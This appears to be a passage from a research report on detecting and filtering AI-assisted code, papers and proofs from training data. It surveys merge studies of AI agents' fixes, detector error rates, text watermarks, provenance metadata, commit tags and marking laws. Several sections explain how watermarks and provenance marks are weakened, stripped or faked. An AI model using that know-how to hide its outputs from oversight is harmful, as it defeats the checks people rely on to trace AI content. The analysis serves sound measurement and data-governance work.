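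In real projects, the decision to merge an AI agent's work often had little to do with the code. Qi and colleagues examined 1,105 performance fixes by AI agents that maintainers had merged or closed. The best predictor of a merge was how often the project had merged agents' work before. Projects that had merged at most 40 percent of earlier agent requests accepted 33 percent of the fixes, while those that had merged over 90 percent accepted 84 percent. Whether a fix changed a test made no detectable difference, as 35 percent of merged fixes and 37 percent of rejected ones did. Maintainers also merged some fixes that didn't help. When Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse.

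The person who accepted a fix was often the one who had asked for it. With three of the six agents, the operator's own account opens the request, and operators merged most of the successful fixes themselves. Of 306 such merges, 209 happened within an hour, nearly all without a written comment. The owner of the audio library wavesurfer.js merged a 19-line fix after four minutes. The fix was meant to store frequency data to avoid recomputing it, but the new code compared a stored value that it had never set, so the program kept recomputing the data. The fix counts as an adopted output because someone kept it, but it reveals almost nothing about what the owner likes in code.

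Qi and colleagues did find one sign of the maintainers' taste. Deletions made up 26 percent of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15 percent in rejected ones, and the difference held within single agents and single projects. They then showed a language model 40 pairs of fixes, without the outcomes, and asked which fix in each pair it would merge. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project. The model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs. It favoured fixes that were easier to read and that replaced code instead of adding new mechanisms. If its success rate held on more pairs, each prediction would provide about a third of a bit of information about the maintainers' choice.

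This is about the closest thing to a directly measured selection signal in technical work. But the judge was Claude Opus, a general-purpose model that had presumably read a lot about what programmers value. Its success shows that the preference is visible in the code, but we don't know whether a solver could learn it from merged code alone.

Rejections are also hard to interpret. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61 percent of them, and the agent Devin had closed 37 of its own requests after a week of inactivity. In Barrak and colleagues' sample, maintainers explicitly rejected about 3 percent of the silent agents' unmerged requests and 6 percent of the disclosed agents'. Counting every closed request as disliked code would mostly capture neglect, replacement and housekeeping.

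*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent requests that received no review fell from over 50 percent to about 12 percent by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human requests. If reviewers now read agents' code more carefully, newer merges may carry more of a selection signal than those from 2025.

### Papers and proofs

AI-assisted writing has spread quickly in science. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) reports that, excluding review articles, a detector flagged 2.7 percent of computer science papers on the preprint site arXiv in 2023 and 23.3 percent in 2025. For review articles, the 2025 figure was 43.3 percent. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) uses shifts in word use to estimate 15.3 percent for abstracts in those fields in 2024 and 26.9 percent in 2025. One of the estimates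 in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), for papers from four large publishers, rises from 12 percent in 2023 to 57 percent in 2025. The methods differ too much to compare the fields.

These figures concern wording. A chemist who asks an AI tool to polish an abstract may accept or refuse each suggestion, but the reviewers mostly judge the chemistry. When they accept the paper, they are choosing the research and only incidentally the AI output.

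The machine-learning conference ICLR can be studied more closely because, as *Science or Slop?* (2026) notes, it publishes scores and decisions for every submission, including rejected ones. *MELD* (2026) ranks ICLR abstracts by how AI-written a detector rates them. The acceptance rate was roughly constant across the bottom nine tenths of that ranking and lower in the top tenth. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) likewise finds higher average AI scores among papers that ICLR and another leading conference, NeurIPS, did not accept. The acceptance rates could mean that reviewers dislike prose that sounds like AI, or that people who write weak papers rely on AI more heavily.

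Some selection follows a rule and involves no taste. The NeurIPS 2026 position-paper track rejected 178 submissions, 18.4 percent of the total, without full review because a detector had flagged much of their text (*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, 2026).

Formal proofs would make a cleaner test than code or papers because software already checks whether they are correct. The maintainers of a proof library such as Mathlib, which collects mathematics written in the checkable language Lean, are left to judge things like naming, length, generality and usefulness to others. But acceptance counts are much scarcer for AI-written proofs than for AI-written code.

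### Essays that readers marked down

AI use can be widespread even when the people who judge the results don't like them. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the 2025 cycle, 56 percent of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector classed as mainly AI-written, although the programme forbade it. Essay quality had risen since ChatGPT appeared, mostly in grammar, style and clarity.

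In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, however, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-point lower chance of admission among otherwise similar applicants, or 2.6 points among those whose essays were also equally good. Isley and colleagues can't rule out hidden differences between applicants, but an experiment supports their interpretation. Five admissions officers rated essays without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They could tell the two apart moderately well, and they gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after adjustment for measured quality.

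The applicants adopted the AI's text, but the officers then selected slightly against whatever looked like AI to them. If readers of technical work do the same, the AI-assisted work that survives will tend to be work that passes for human. Such work may be harder for a developer of a domain-restricted solver to filter out, and it would also carry information about what people find suspicious. Maintainers may also select mildly against work that looks like AI. Barrak and colleagues found that, within the same projects, disclosed agents' requests succeeded 10.4 points less often than human ones, while silent agents' requests succeeded only 4.0 points less often. But a manual review of 60 refused agent requests found only four where anyone had objected to AI authorship.

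### Published and chosen

Many AI-assisted artifacts involved no real choice between outputs, so a good estimate of how common AI-assisted work is gives an upper limit on the adopted share. The web estimate can serve as a rough upper limit, but counts of agent traces in code can't, because they miss so much AI assistance.

The retraining model's ceiling on how much more common an output can become, (1 − *s*)/(1 − *Ks*), depends heavily on how far the true share falls below the limit. If people picked every AI-assisted web page from four drafts, *s* is 0.24 and the ceiling is 19, which is hardly a restriction. If they picked only a quarter of those pages that way, and the rest count as fixed reference data, *s* is 0.06 and the ceiling is 1.24. Nobody has measured which of these is closer to the truth.

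Publication doesn't show that an author read the text closely. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers added to PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical research, in August 2025 contained about 8,140 invented references. Scientists presumably didn't want invented references in their papers, so a model that learned what they approve of from these papers would be learning partly from their oversights.

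The selection signal is clearest where both accepted and refused work is public, as with pull requests and ICLR submissions. Researchers need such records to measure the signal, but a solver could also learn the most about people from them. If a training set includes closed pull requests and their comments, the solver is trained on the rejected code, the accepted code and sometimes the maintainer's reasons.

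## Controlled tests of detectors

Visokay and colleagues could correct their web estimate for detector errors because they only needed a total, but a developer who filters training data has to classify every file. Researchers measure how often detectors misclassify text by running them on texts of known origin. The best detectors are almost perfect on some tests, but they can fail almost completely on text from the next AI model, and they do much worse on code.

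### How detectors work

One common type of detector scores how predictable a text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and AI tools tend to choose words with a high probability. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. If the words in a text have a typical probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. Text on a routine subject is predictable whoever writes it, so the detector Binoculars compares a text's perplexity with a second figure, calculated from a pair of language models, for how surprising text in that context would normally be. Detectors of this kind need no examples of AI writing, which should in principle help them with new AI models.

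The other main design is a classifier, a model that learns from texts labelled as human-written or AI-written. It can use any difference between the two groups, such as favourite words or punctuation. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) warns that a classifier may therefore learn a mixture of where a text came from and how its author writes. Some conferences and journals use Pangram, a commercial classifier. Neither design looks for watermarks.

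With either design, the developer has to choose a threshold that balances false positives against misses. A common method is to score a large set of human texts and put the threshold at the 99th percentile, so that the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of them. That rate holds only for human texts like those in the set, which is why Visokay and colleagues' main detector could flag so many old bilingual web pages. Its mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector more than the writing did.

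### What happens when a new AI model comes out

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested how well detectors keep up with new language models. They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT. Twenty-three versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrote each abstract by condensing it into bullet points and then expanding the points into a new abstract. They trained classifiers to tell the originals from the rewrites, and used other abstracts from the same journal to set each classifier's false positive rate at 1 percent.

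Classifiers trained on the same model version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9 percent of the rewrites across the 23 versions. In practice, text from a new model usually appears before anyone has trained a detector on it. Classifiers trained only on a vendor's earlier versions caught more than 85 percent of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. For the other two, they caught 26.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.8 percent for Muse-Glimmer, an openly downloadable model that Meta released in August 2026. Loosening the threshold to allow a 5 percent false positive rate raised these figures to only 57.9 percent for GPT-5 and 14.0 percent for Muse-Glimmer.

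A detector's age alone didn't determine how well it worked on newer models. A classifier trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86 percent of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which came out almost two years later, while one trained on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6 percent of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards. The more two versions' vocabularies differed, measured by how often they used each word, the worse a classifier trained on one did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. A developer could therefore compare a new model's vocabulary with that of older ones to decide whether a detector needs retesting.

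Detectors trained on text from newer models also fail on text from older ones. Classifiers trained on the three newest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2 percent of the rewrites by GPT-4. This matters more for a training corpus than for a journal that mostly receives new manuscripts, because the web holds AI text from every year since 2022. A developer therefore can't just replace an old detector with a new one.

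Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering all 23 versions at once. Their combined screen runs 23 classifiers, one for each version, and removes an abstract if any of them flags it. It missed 1.4 percent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites and a smaller share of every other version's. But the classifiers often flagged different human abstracts, so the false positive rate rose from 1.4 percent with one classifier to 11.9 percent with all 23.

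The alternative was a pooled detector, a single classifier trained on rewrites from all the versions. It flagged only 0.8 percent of human abstracts and missed a median of 2.8 percent of rewrites. But it missed 33.8 percent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though some of those were in its training data, and training it on every available rewrite didn't fix this. Nakajima and Mizuno also tested a compromise between the two screens, raising the thresholds of the 23 classifiers until the combined screen flagged only 1.1 percent of human abstracts. It then missed 16.4 percent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

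The commercial detector, Pangram 3.3.2, also erred mostly by missing AI rewrites, and the imbalance was much larger. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5 percent of GPT-5's rewrites, its best result, and 79.8 percent of Muse-Glimmer's, its worst. Its developer has since retired that version. Four free detectors, used without further training, missed more than two thirds of the rewrites by every model version.

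These results somewhat overstate how well the trained classifiers work, which learned from the same journal they were tested on. The study also left out models from Anthropic and Google, so error rates on text from those models could be higher or lower.

### A million documents

The residual share shows what such error rates would mean for a training set. Suppose a developer collects a million documents and 24 percent are AI-assisted, as on the web, giving 240,000 AI-assisted documents and 760,000 human ones. Suppose also that every AI-assisted document is as hard to catch as a Muse-Glimmer rewrite, the worst case for all the screens.

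The pooled detector would miss 33.8 percent of the AI-assisted documents, or about 81,000, and wrongly remove about 6,000 human ones. The residual share would be 81,000 / (81,000 + 754,000), or 9.7 percent. The table gives the same calculation for the other screens. Its last two columns treat every remaining AI-assisted document as an adopted output, so *s* equals the residual share. The first of these columns gives *s*(1 − *s*)², the factor in the guaranteed minimum effect of people's preferences. The second gives the ceiling on how much more common an output can become when people choose among four outputs.

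| Screen | AI-assisted documents left | Human documents lost | Residual share | *s*(1 − *s*)² | Ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 240,000 | 0 | 24.0% | 0.139 | 19 |
| Commercial detector | 192,000 | 150 | 20.1% | 0.128 | 4.1 |
| Pooled detector | 81,000 | 6,000 | 9.7% | 0.079 | 1.48 |
| Combined screen, stricter thresholds | 39,000 | 8,400 | 5.0% | 0.045 | 1.19 |
| Combined screen, original thresholds | 3,400 | 90,000 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 1.02 |

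The pooled detector removes two thirds of the AI-assisted documents, but the guaranteed minimum, a loose bound for large *s*, falls by less than half. The ceiling falls from 19 to 1.48. The combined screen with its original thresholds removes nearly all AI-assisted work, but also about 90,000 human documents, or one in eight. With stricter thresholds, it keeps more than 80,000 of those human documents and leaves a residual AI-assisted share of 5 percent, which seems the better choice unless human data is plentiful.

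A real collection would contain work from many AI models, most of them easier to detect than Muse-Glimmer. At the pooled detector's median miss rate of 2.8 percent, the residual share would be 0.9 percent. The residual share could therefore vary tenfold with the same detector, depending on which models people had used, which developers usually don't know. These figures all come from rewritten abstracts, and other kinds of work can be much harder to judge.

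### Edited and mixed text

Many people ask an AI tool to improve a draft without replacing it. Nakajima and Mizuno repeated their test on 500 abstracts with a prompt that asked only for more clarity and coherence. Even the classifiers trained on the right version caught a median of only 75.9 percent of the edited abstracts, compared with 97.3 percent of full rewrites in a test of the same size. For the hardest version, they caught 36.6 percent.

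Visokay and colleagues compared their two detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written together with current AI models. In a typical text, the AI had produced about three quarters of the words. Their main detector, an open classifier from Pangram's developer, flagged 94.2 percent of these texts, while Binoculars, which scores how predictable a text is, flagged 34.1 percent. On English text written entirely by AI, both caught about 72 percent. Mixing human and AI writing therefore seems to hurt predictability scores far more than it hurts a good classifier.

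If a detector misses human writing that an AI only polished, the error may do little harm to a domain-restricted solver, because the text contains little AI output that a person could have selected. Missing a co-written text could matter more. Shill and Nandi (2026) found in *Attacking Only Half the Data* that people who want to hide AI involvement can make detection much harder.

### Code

Style should reveal less about who wrote a program than about who wrote an essay, because a program has to run and this leaves its author less freedom. Tests on code largely support this expectation. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,541 human files with 11,773 files that an AI model had written or changed, wholly or in part. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, six predictability scores detected on average less than 1 percent of the AI-involved files, which is no better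 than flagging files at random.

Xu and colleagues' own detector did much better. It uses two copies of a language model for code, one tuned on AI-written files and the other on human files. For each piece of a file, it subtracts how predictable the piece is under one copy from how predictable it is under the other, which cancels out how predictable the code would be whoever wrote it. The best version caught an average of 48.4 percent of the AI-involved files. If 24 percent of a code collection were AI-assisted, about 14 percent of what remained after filtering with this detector would still be AI-assisted.

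Files partly written by AI were the hardest to detect. When AI had written a whole file, the strongest of the earlier classifiers ranked it as more AI-like than a human file about 95 percent of the time. That fell to 65 and 57 percent in two tests where AI had written only parts of a human's file, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is a serious weakness because coding assistants often work inside existing files.

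Much of the evidence was in the comments. A simpler version of Xu and colleagues' detector caught 47.1 percent of the AI-involved files when it scored everything, 21.4 percent without the comments, and 6.4 percent from code tokens alone. In the same collection, running a detector that caught only 6.4 percent would have little point, because 23 percent of the remaining files would still be AI-involved. OpenRTLSet's comments have already been removed, so anyone filtering it would probably lack most of the usable evidence. Developers building a new dataset should run the detector before cleaning the code.

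On 19,445 files of real code from repositories created before 2022, the false positive rate remained low, between 0.55 and 0.81 percent. But Xu and colleagues found that the worst rate for a single programming language was about ten times the overall rate. *MultiAIGCD* (2025) reports that detectors also caught AI code less reliably in languages missing from their training data, with a particularly large drop for Go. A detector for Verilog would presumably need training examples in Verilog and a threshold set for that language.

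At the line level, Xu and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 17.3 percent of the old human code. It isn't accurate enough to let a developer keep the human code in mixed files by deleting only the lines it flags.

### Formulas and proofs

Mathematics was easier than code for detectors trained on it. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) took proofs and paragraphs from papers written between 2019 and 2021. They removed one passage at a time and asked one of 15 language models to write a replacement using the rest of the paper. This produced about 47,000 pairs of human and AI proofs.

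Pangram 4, the successor to the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested, did poorly on text copied from PDF files. At its normal settings, it caught 32.4 percent of the proofs by leading AI models, compared with 69.4 percent of the ordinary prose. Binoculars caught 0.1 percent of the proofs at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Huang and colleagues also trained their own classifiers on such passages. At the same false positive rate, these caught 87.7 percent of the proofs from the copied text, 93.8 percent from the LaTeX source (the code that authors use to typeset formulas), and 91.8 percent from pictures of the page.

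Huang and colleagues found that detection fell as the share of formulas in a passage rose, but they still caught over 80 percent of proofs that consisted mostly of formulas. General detectors seem to fail on mathematics mainly because nobody trained them for it. Copying text out of a PDF destroys much of the formatting, so a developer who has the source files should run the detector on those.

Mathematicians also have some freedom in how they argue. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI models re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* and compared which earlier results each proof cited. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.6 shared on average about 68 percent of the results that either cited, while a run and the original shared only 37 percent. About 40 percent of the citations in the AI proofs were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared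 with 13 percent in Euclid.

The AI took a genuinely different route from Euclid's in about 10 percent of the propositions where his proofs were shortest and 69 percent of those where they were longest. How much a proof reveals about its author may therefore depend on its length, from almost nothing for a short lemma to a lot for a long proof. But Euclid is only one human author, and two modern mathematicians might differ from each other as much as either differs from the AI.

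*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) found a similar contrast in Lean proofs. It compared four AI-generated Lean libraries with two human-written ones and with Mathlib. Proofs in the AI-generated libraries contained 0.81 to 3.22 intermediate facts per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-written ones. Human authors more often turned such facts into separate, reusable lemmas.

But Mathlib's community also keeps a collection of one-off proofs outside the main library, and these contain 0.89 intermediate facts per theorem. A detector that relied on this feature would tend to flag them as AI-generated. Other features separate the groups better. In the AI-generated libraries, 14 to 37 percent of definitions and theorems are private (other files can't use them), compared with 3.3 percent in the one-off collection. Asher and Pellegrino describe whole libraries, so their figures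 don't give an error rate for a single proof.

### Which human work gets thrown away

False positives can fall heavily on particular groups of writers. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recounts a 2023 study that tested seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors flagged 61.3 percent of the essays as AI-generated on average, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. Schnell cautions that the result may not hold for current detectors.

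There is some evidence that this doesn't hold for the better commercial detectors. Isley and colleagues ran the detector GPTZero on admissions essays from the three application cycles before ChatGPT, and it flagged almost none. They found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test.

Park and colleagues tested 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers from 2018 to 2022 and found false positive rates ranging from 0 to 100 percent. Four simple predictability scores flagged almost every manuscript. Binoculars flagged almost none, but in Nakajima and Mizuno's test it caught a median of only 2.5 percent of the AI rewrites. A developer could lower the highest false positive rates by choosing new thresholds, but would then miss more AI text.

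Park and colleagues also tested a version of each manuscript that a professional human editor had corrected. The editing lowered the false positive rate of MAGE, a classifier, from 16.7 to 7.6 percent, but raised the rate of Fast-DetectGPT, a predictability score, from 25.2 to 31.6 percent. Nobody had used AI to rewrite either version, so the detectors were responding to style.

Text length also affects how often detectors flag human writing. Shill and Nandi set the classifier RADAR to flag 1 percent of human documents, but it flagged 61 percent of human texts that they had cut to 50 words. A filter may therefore remove short notes and abstracts much more often than full papers.

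A detector with an overall false positive rate of 1 percent could still remove much of the human work in a rare programming language, or many papers from one country. These losses could leave a solver weak in whole areas of its field, though they don't put adopted outputs back into the training set.

### Which AI-assisted work gets through

The residual share counts all missed files equally, but detectors miss AI-assisted work more often in some subjects, and from some AI models, than others. Pangram, for example, missed 45.2 percent of Nakajima and Mizuno's rewrites in the health sciences and 26.5 percent in the social sciences. It would be worse for a domain-restricted solver if detectors also tended to miss the work that reveals most about people.

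Suppose engineers accepted 900 AI-written circuits without much thought and carefully chose and reworked another 100. A detector that misses 10 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second would leave 90 hasty circuits and 50 careful ones. It would remove 86 percent of the AI-assisted circuits but only half of the careful ones, so their share of the AI-assisted work would rise from 10 to 36 percent. The reassuring theory about small leaks rests on the assumption that the leaked outputs are typical, which these wouldn't be.

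Detectors may plausibly miss more of the work people edited heavily, since each edit replaces some of the AI's wording with the editor's, but this is an inference. The results on mixed code are consistent with it, although in most of those tests AI had added to a human's file. None of the tests followed people who reworked an AI draft until they were happy with it. The 94.2 percent detection rate for co-written essays also suggests that a good classifier can still detect AI use despite a fair amount of human involvement.

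Formal proofs may be especially prone to the problem. *ProofJudge* (2026) reports that AI-written proofs often fall short of the standards that Mathlib's reviewers enforce. An AI-assisted proof has probably lost many of its AI features by the time Mathlib accepts it, and their replacements reflect the reviewers' preferences. Asher and Pellegrino count a library as human-written if people review every contribution, even when AI drafted some of it, so their comparison can't show how reviewed AI-assisted proofs differ from purely human ones.

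It is less clear whether detectors miss more of the outputs that people like best, as the admissions officers' low marks for suspected AI essays might suggest. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, GPTZero flagged 67.8 percent of the essays that officers thought were AI-written and 29.6 percent of those they thought were human. This difference would appear whenever officers and detector were both often right, so it doesn't show that the detector was more likely to miss the AI essays officers preferred. The opposite is also possible, because tuning on human ratings might make the outputs people like best the most typical of AI and the easiest to catch. A direct test would have people choose among several outputs and then compare a detector's miss rates on the chosen and rejected ones.

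A second detector would catch only some of what the first one missed, because detectors tend to miss the same texts. On a large benchmark, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 missed 36 percent of the AI texts that the same developer's open classifier had missed, compared with 4 percent of those the classifier had caught. Binoculars works on a different principle, but its misses were still moderately correlated with the open classifier's, at 0.27.

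## Audits of provenance records

Provenance records can identify AI-assisted works that every detector misses. But audits from 2025 and 2026 found many works with no record, either because nobody had added one or because ordinary copying had removed it. The gaps are especially large for code, which many domain-restricted solvers would need.

### Signed metadata

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an open standard for attaching metadata to images, videos and other files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this metadata, called a manifest, as a set of statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The camera, editing program or AI tool that handles the file adds the manifest and signs it cryptographically so software can check whether anyone has altered it.

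A valid signature proves fairly little. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard guarantees only that a checker can detect tampering with the manifest and changes to certain parts of the file. It can't reveal unrecorded events, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip the manifest, so a missing manifest doesn't show where a file came from. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that someone can also attach a fake manifest once the original is gone.

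In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested how well such marks survive publication. They asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image or video of a person walking down a street. Of the 17 resulting files, 15 carried machine-readable marks. The researchers posted all 17 files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos on YouTube as well. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61 percent) as AI-made. Instagram had labelled 14 of its 17 uploads, and X had labelled seven.

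When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the posts again, most of the original marks were gone. The main exceptions were marks that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could read, including SynthID, Google's watermark in the picture itself. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded files. On the other platforms, a developer who collected the files without the web pages would usually lose the platform's label as well.

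The test used one prompt and one account per platform, so the exact percentages may not hold for other prompts or accounts. It also covered only images and videos, while a solver would mostly train on text and code. Anthropic, for example, attaches C2PA manifests to image files such as PNG and SVG, but uses a watermark for text.

### Watermarks in generated text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing at random when several would do. A statistical watermark makes these choices depend on a secret key instead, which leaves a pattern that readers don't notice but anyone with the key can check for.

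*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains how this works in SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024. The program draws several candidate tokens from the model and gives each a score that depends on the key and the preceding tokens. It then runs a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins. To check a passage, a detector recalculates the scores and averages them. The average tends to be higher in watermarked text.

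A simplified version shows why this works poorly on code. Suppose every score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each token comes from a single match between two candidates. Unmarked text then averages 0.5. If the next token is equally likely to be either of two words, the candidates differ half the time. The winner of a match between different candidates scores 1 three times out of four, so marked text averages 0.625. If one token has a 95 percent probability and there is one alternative, the candidates differ only 9.5 percent of the time, and the average is 0.524.

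At a 1 percent false positive rate, a detector would catch about half of 90-token prose passages, but code would need to be about 2,400 tokens long for the same detection rate. These lengths are only illustrative because the real scheme runs many matches per token.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two openly downloadable models. At a 1 percent false positive rate, their detector caught 39 percent of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 percent at 400 tokens. On code, it was close to guessing, scoring a watermarked program higher than an unmarked one only 55 to 57 percent of the time. Between 25 and 31 percent of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

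Most of those programs were short, and the watermark might be easier to detect in longer files. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple average instead of the trained detector that the public software offers. Nobody outside the companies knows how strongly Gemini or Claude applies its watermark, so the commercial versions could do better or worse.

Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, although comments can carry it. A developer who strips comments from a dataset would therefore remove much of the watermark.

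The watermark remains in text that people copy and paste, and it usually survives light editing. Paraphrasing with another model weakens it substantially, and translation can remove it. But Claude's translations carry the full watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. A filter would then discard a human-made argument because Claude translated it.

By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for every Claude model in its table, including older ones. The watermark may be unreliable for six of these models if a programmer changes the settings that control randomness. Text generated before Anthropic added the watermark remains unmarked.

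Anthropic also restricts access to the detector to groups such as regulators and independent researchers, and to selected companies that need to check their own Claude outputs. A developer filtering a training set might not qualify. Each AI company uses its own keys, and there is no shared detector, so the developer would need access from every company whose text might be in the set.

### Disclosure statements in papers

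Many journals ask authors to disclose their use of AI, but usually nobody checks whether the disclosures are complete. The disclosure often appears near the acknowledgements, so a developer who extracts only the abstract or the proofs would lose it.

Few authors disclosed AI use in the first years after ChatGPT's release. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 70 percent of 5,114 journals had an AI policy, and most of these policies required disclosure. Only 76 (0.1 percent) of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed AI use. For comparison, *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites estimates that AI had modified 17.5 percent of computer science papers and 5 percent of mathematics papers on arXiv in 2024.

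Newer counts of disclosures are higher but still far below estimated use. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosures in 1.1 percent of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7 percent from 2025. The earlier estimate from word use was that 26.9 percent of civil and environmental engineering abstracts were AI-assisted in 2025. If engineering as a whole is similar, about one in seven AI-assisted articles that year disclosed the assistance. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and the count misses disclosures with unusual wording.

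How publishers ask for disclosure seems to matter. Most of the engineering disclosures came from one publisher, which the study links to Elsevier's request for a separate declaration. A formal requirement alone may achieve little. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 96 of 100 journals required disclosure, but in an ophthalmology journal whose publisher had issued similar guidance, *Lexical Diffusion* found disclosures in only 28 of 633 articles. Authors may also have a reason not to disclose. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) discusses evidence that disclosing AI use can make non-experts think less of a researcher before judging the work.

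Computer science conferences get many more disclosures. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) analysed 13,867 statements and found them in 40 percent of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, and 64 percent of submissions to ICLR 2026. Some authors used the statement to say they had not used AI, so these figures are not exact rates of AI use.

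Disclosures at these conferences are hard to filter on because authors report so much minor help, most often with polishing text and editing code. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 researchers, who thought disclosure mattered more for research design and for work in which people had little involvement. Removing every paper with a disclosure would discard much of ICLR's research, often because an AI tool had tidied the prose.

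### AI co-authors in software commits

Programmers save changes to a project as commits, each with a short message. A line beginning "Co-authored-by:" at the end of the message can name an AI tool. The tool often adds this line, but a programmer can also type or delete it. The line is easy to fake, so it proves only that someone attributed the commit to the tool.

Some projects now ask for such tags. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes picoclaw, a project that requires contributors to state whether their code is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. It is unclear how many contributors follow these rules.

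Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for signs of AI tools. In data up to October 2025, they found 850,157 commits with traces of Claude Code. A developer who searched only for the tool's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3 percent. Most of the others named Claude in the commit message.

Other tools leave hardly any tags. Khosravani and Mockus found configuration files for GitHub Copilot in 92,276 projects by December 2024, but traces of it in fewer than 0.5 percent of commits. Cursor and Windsurf left configuration files in thousands of projects and no detectable trace in commits. Even for Claude, only 63.6 percent of the projects with its configuration files in April 2026 had commits that showed its involvement. Some of the rest may never have used Claude, but others probably used it without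 leaving a tag.

A developer should check pull requests as well as commits, because they provide evidence of different tools. Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with an independent count of agents' pull requests. That count missed 79 percent of the Claude Code adopters they had found through commits, while commits revealed almost none of the adopters of OpenAI's Codex.

These tags are stored in a project's history, not in the code file, so they are lost when someone copies only the file. They are also hard to apply to files that mix human and AI work. A tag can show that AI contributed to one change in a file, but a later version may contain dozens of changes by people. Removing the file from the training data would discard their work, but keeping it would include the AI's contribution.

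### Marking laws in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their outputs in a machine-readable way. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, a later amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. That deadline has passed, and companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

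The marking duty does not cover source code. The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) exclude code that a computer is meant to interpret, compile or execute, along with comments integral to it. The law firm William Fry expects companies will still have to mark separate documentation and explanations. The guidelines don't mention proofs, but a proof in ordinary mathematical prose fits their definition of text. A Lean proof or a Verilog circuit would probably count as source code.

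Companies also need not mark grammar corrections or translations, or engineering designs that stay within the company. AI systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research are exempt too, so a laboratory that used one to find a proof might not have to mark it.

The duty only partly covers openly downloadable models. The European Commission's guidelines apply it to complete AI systems, even open-source ones, but not to a bare model that others can build into a system. Also, a watermark like SynthID-Text is added as the model chooses each token, so someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can switch it off.

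Rijsbosch and colleagues note that China and California also have marking laws. China's rules took effect in September 2025 and cover text, images, audio and video, though whether code counts as text is less clear. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, so it doesn't cover code or written proofs. A 2025 amendment adds duties from January 2027 for websites that host downloadable AI systems, but doesn't extend the law to text.

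### Removing whatever carries an AI mark

The simplest way to use these records is an exclusion list, which removes every work that carries an AI mark and keeps everything else. It can catch an AI-assisted work only if the work received a mark and the mark survived:

share caught = share marked × share of marks that survive.

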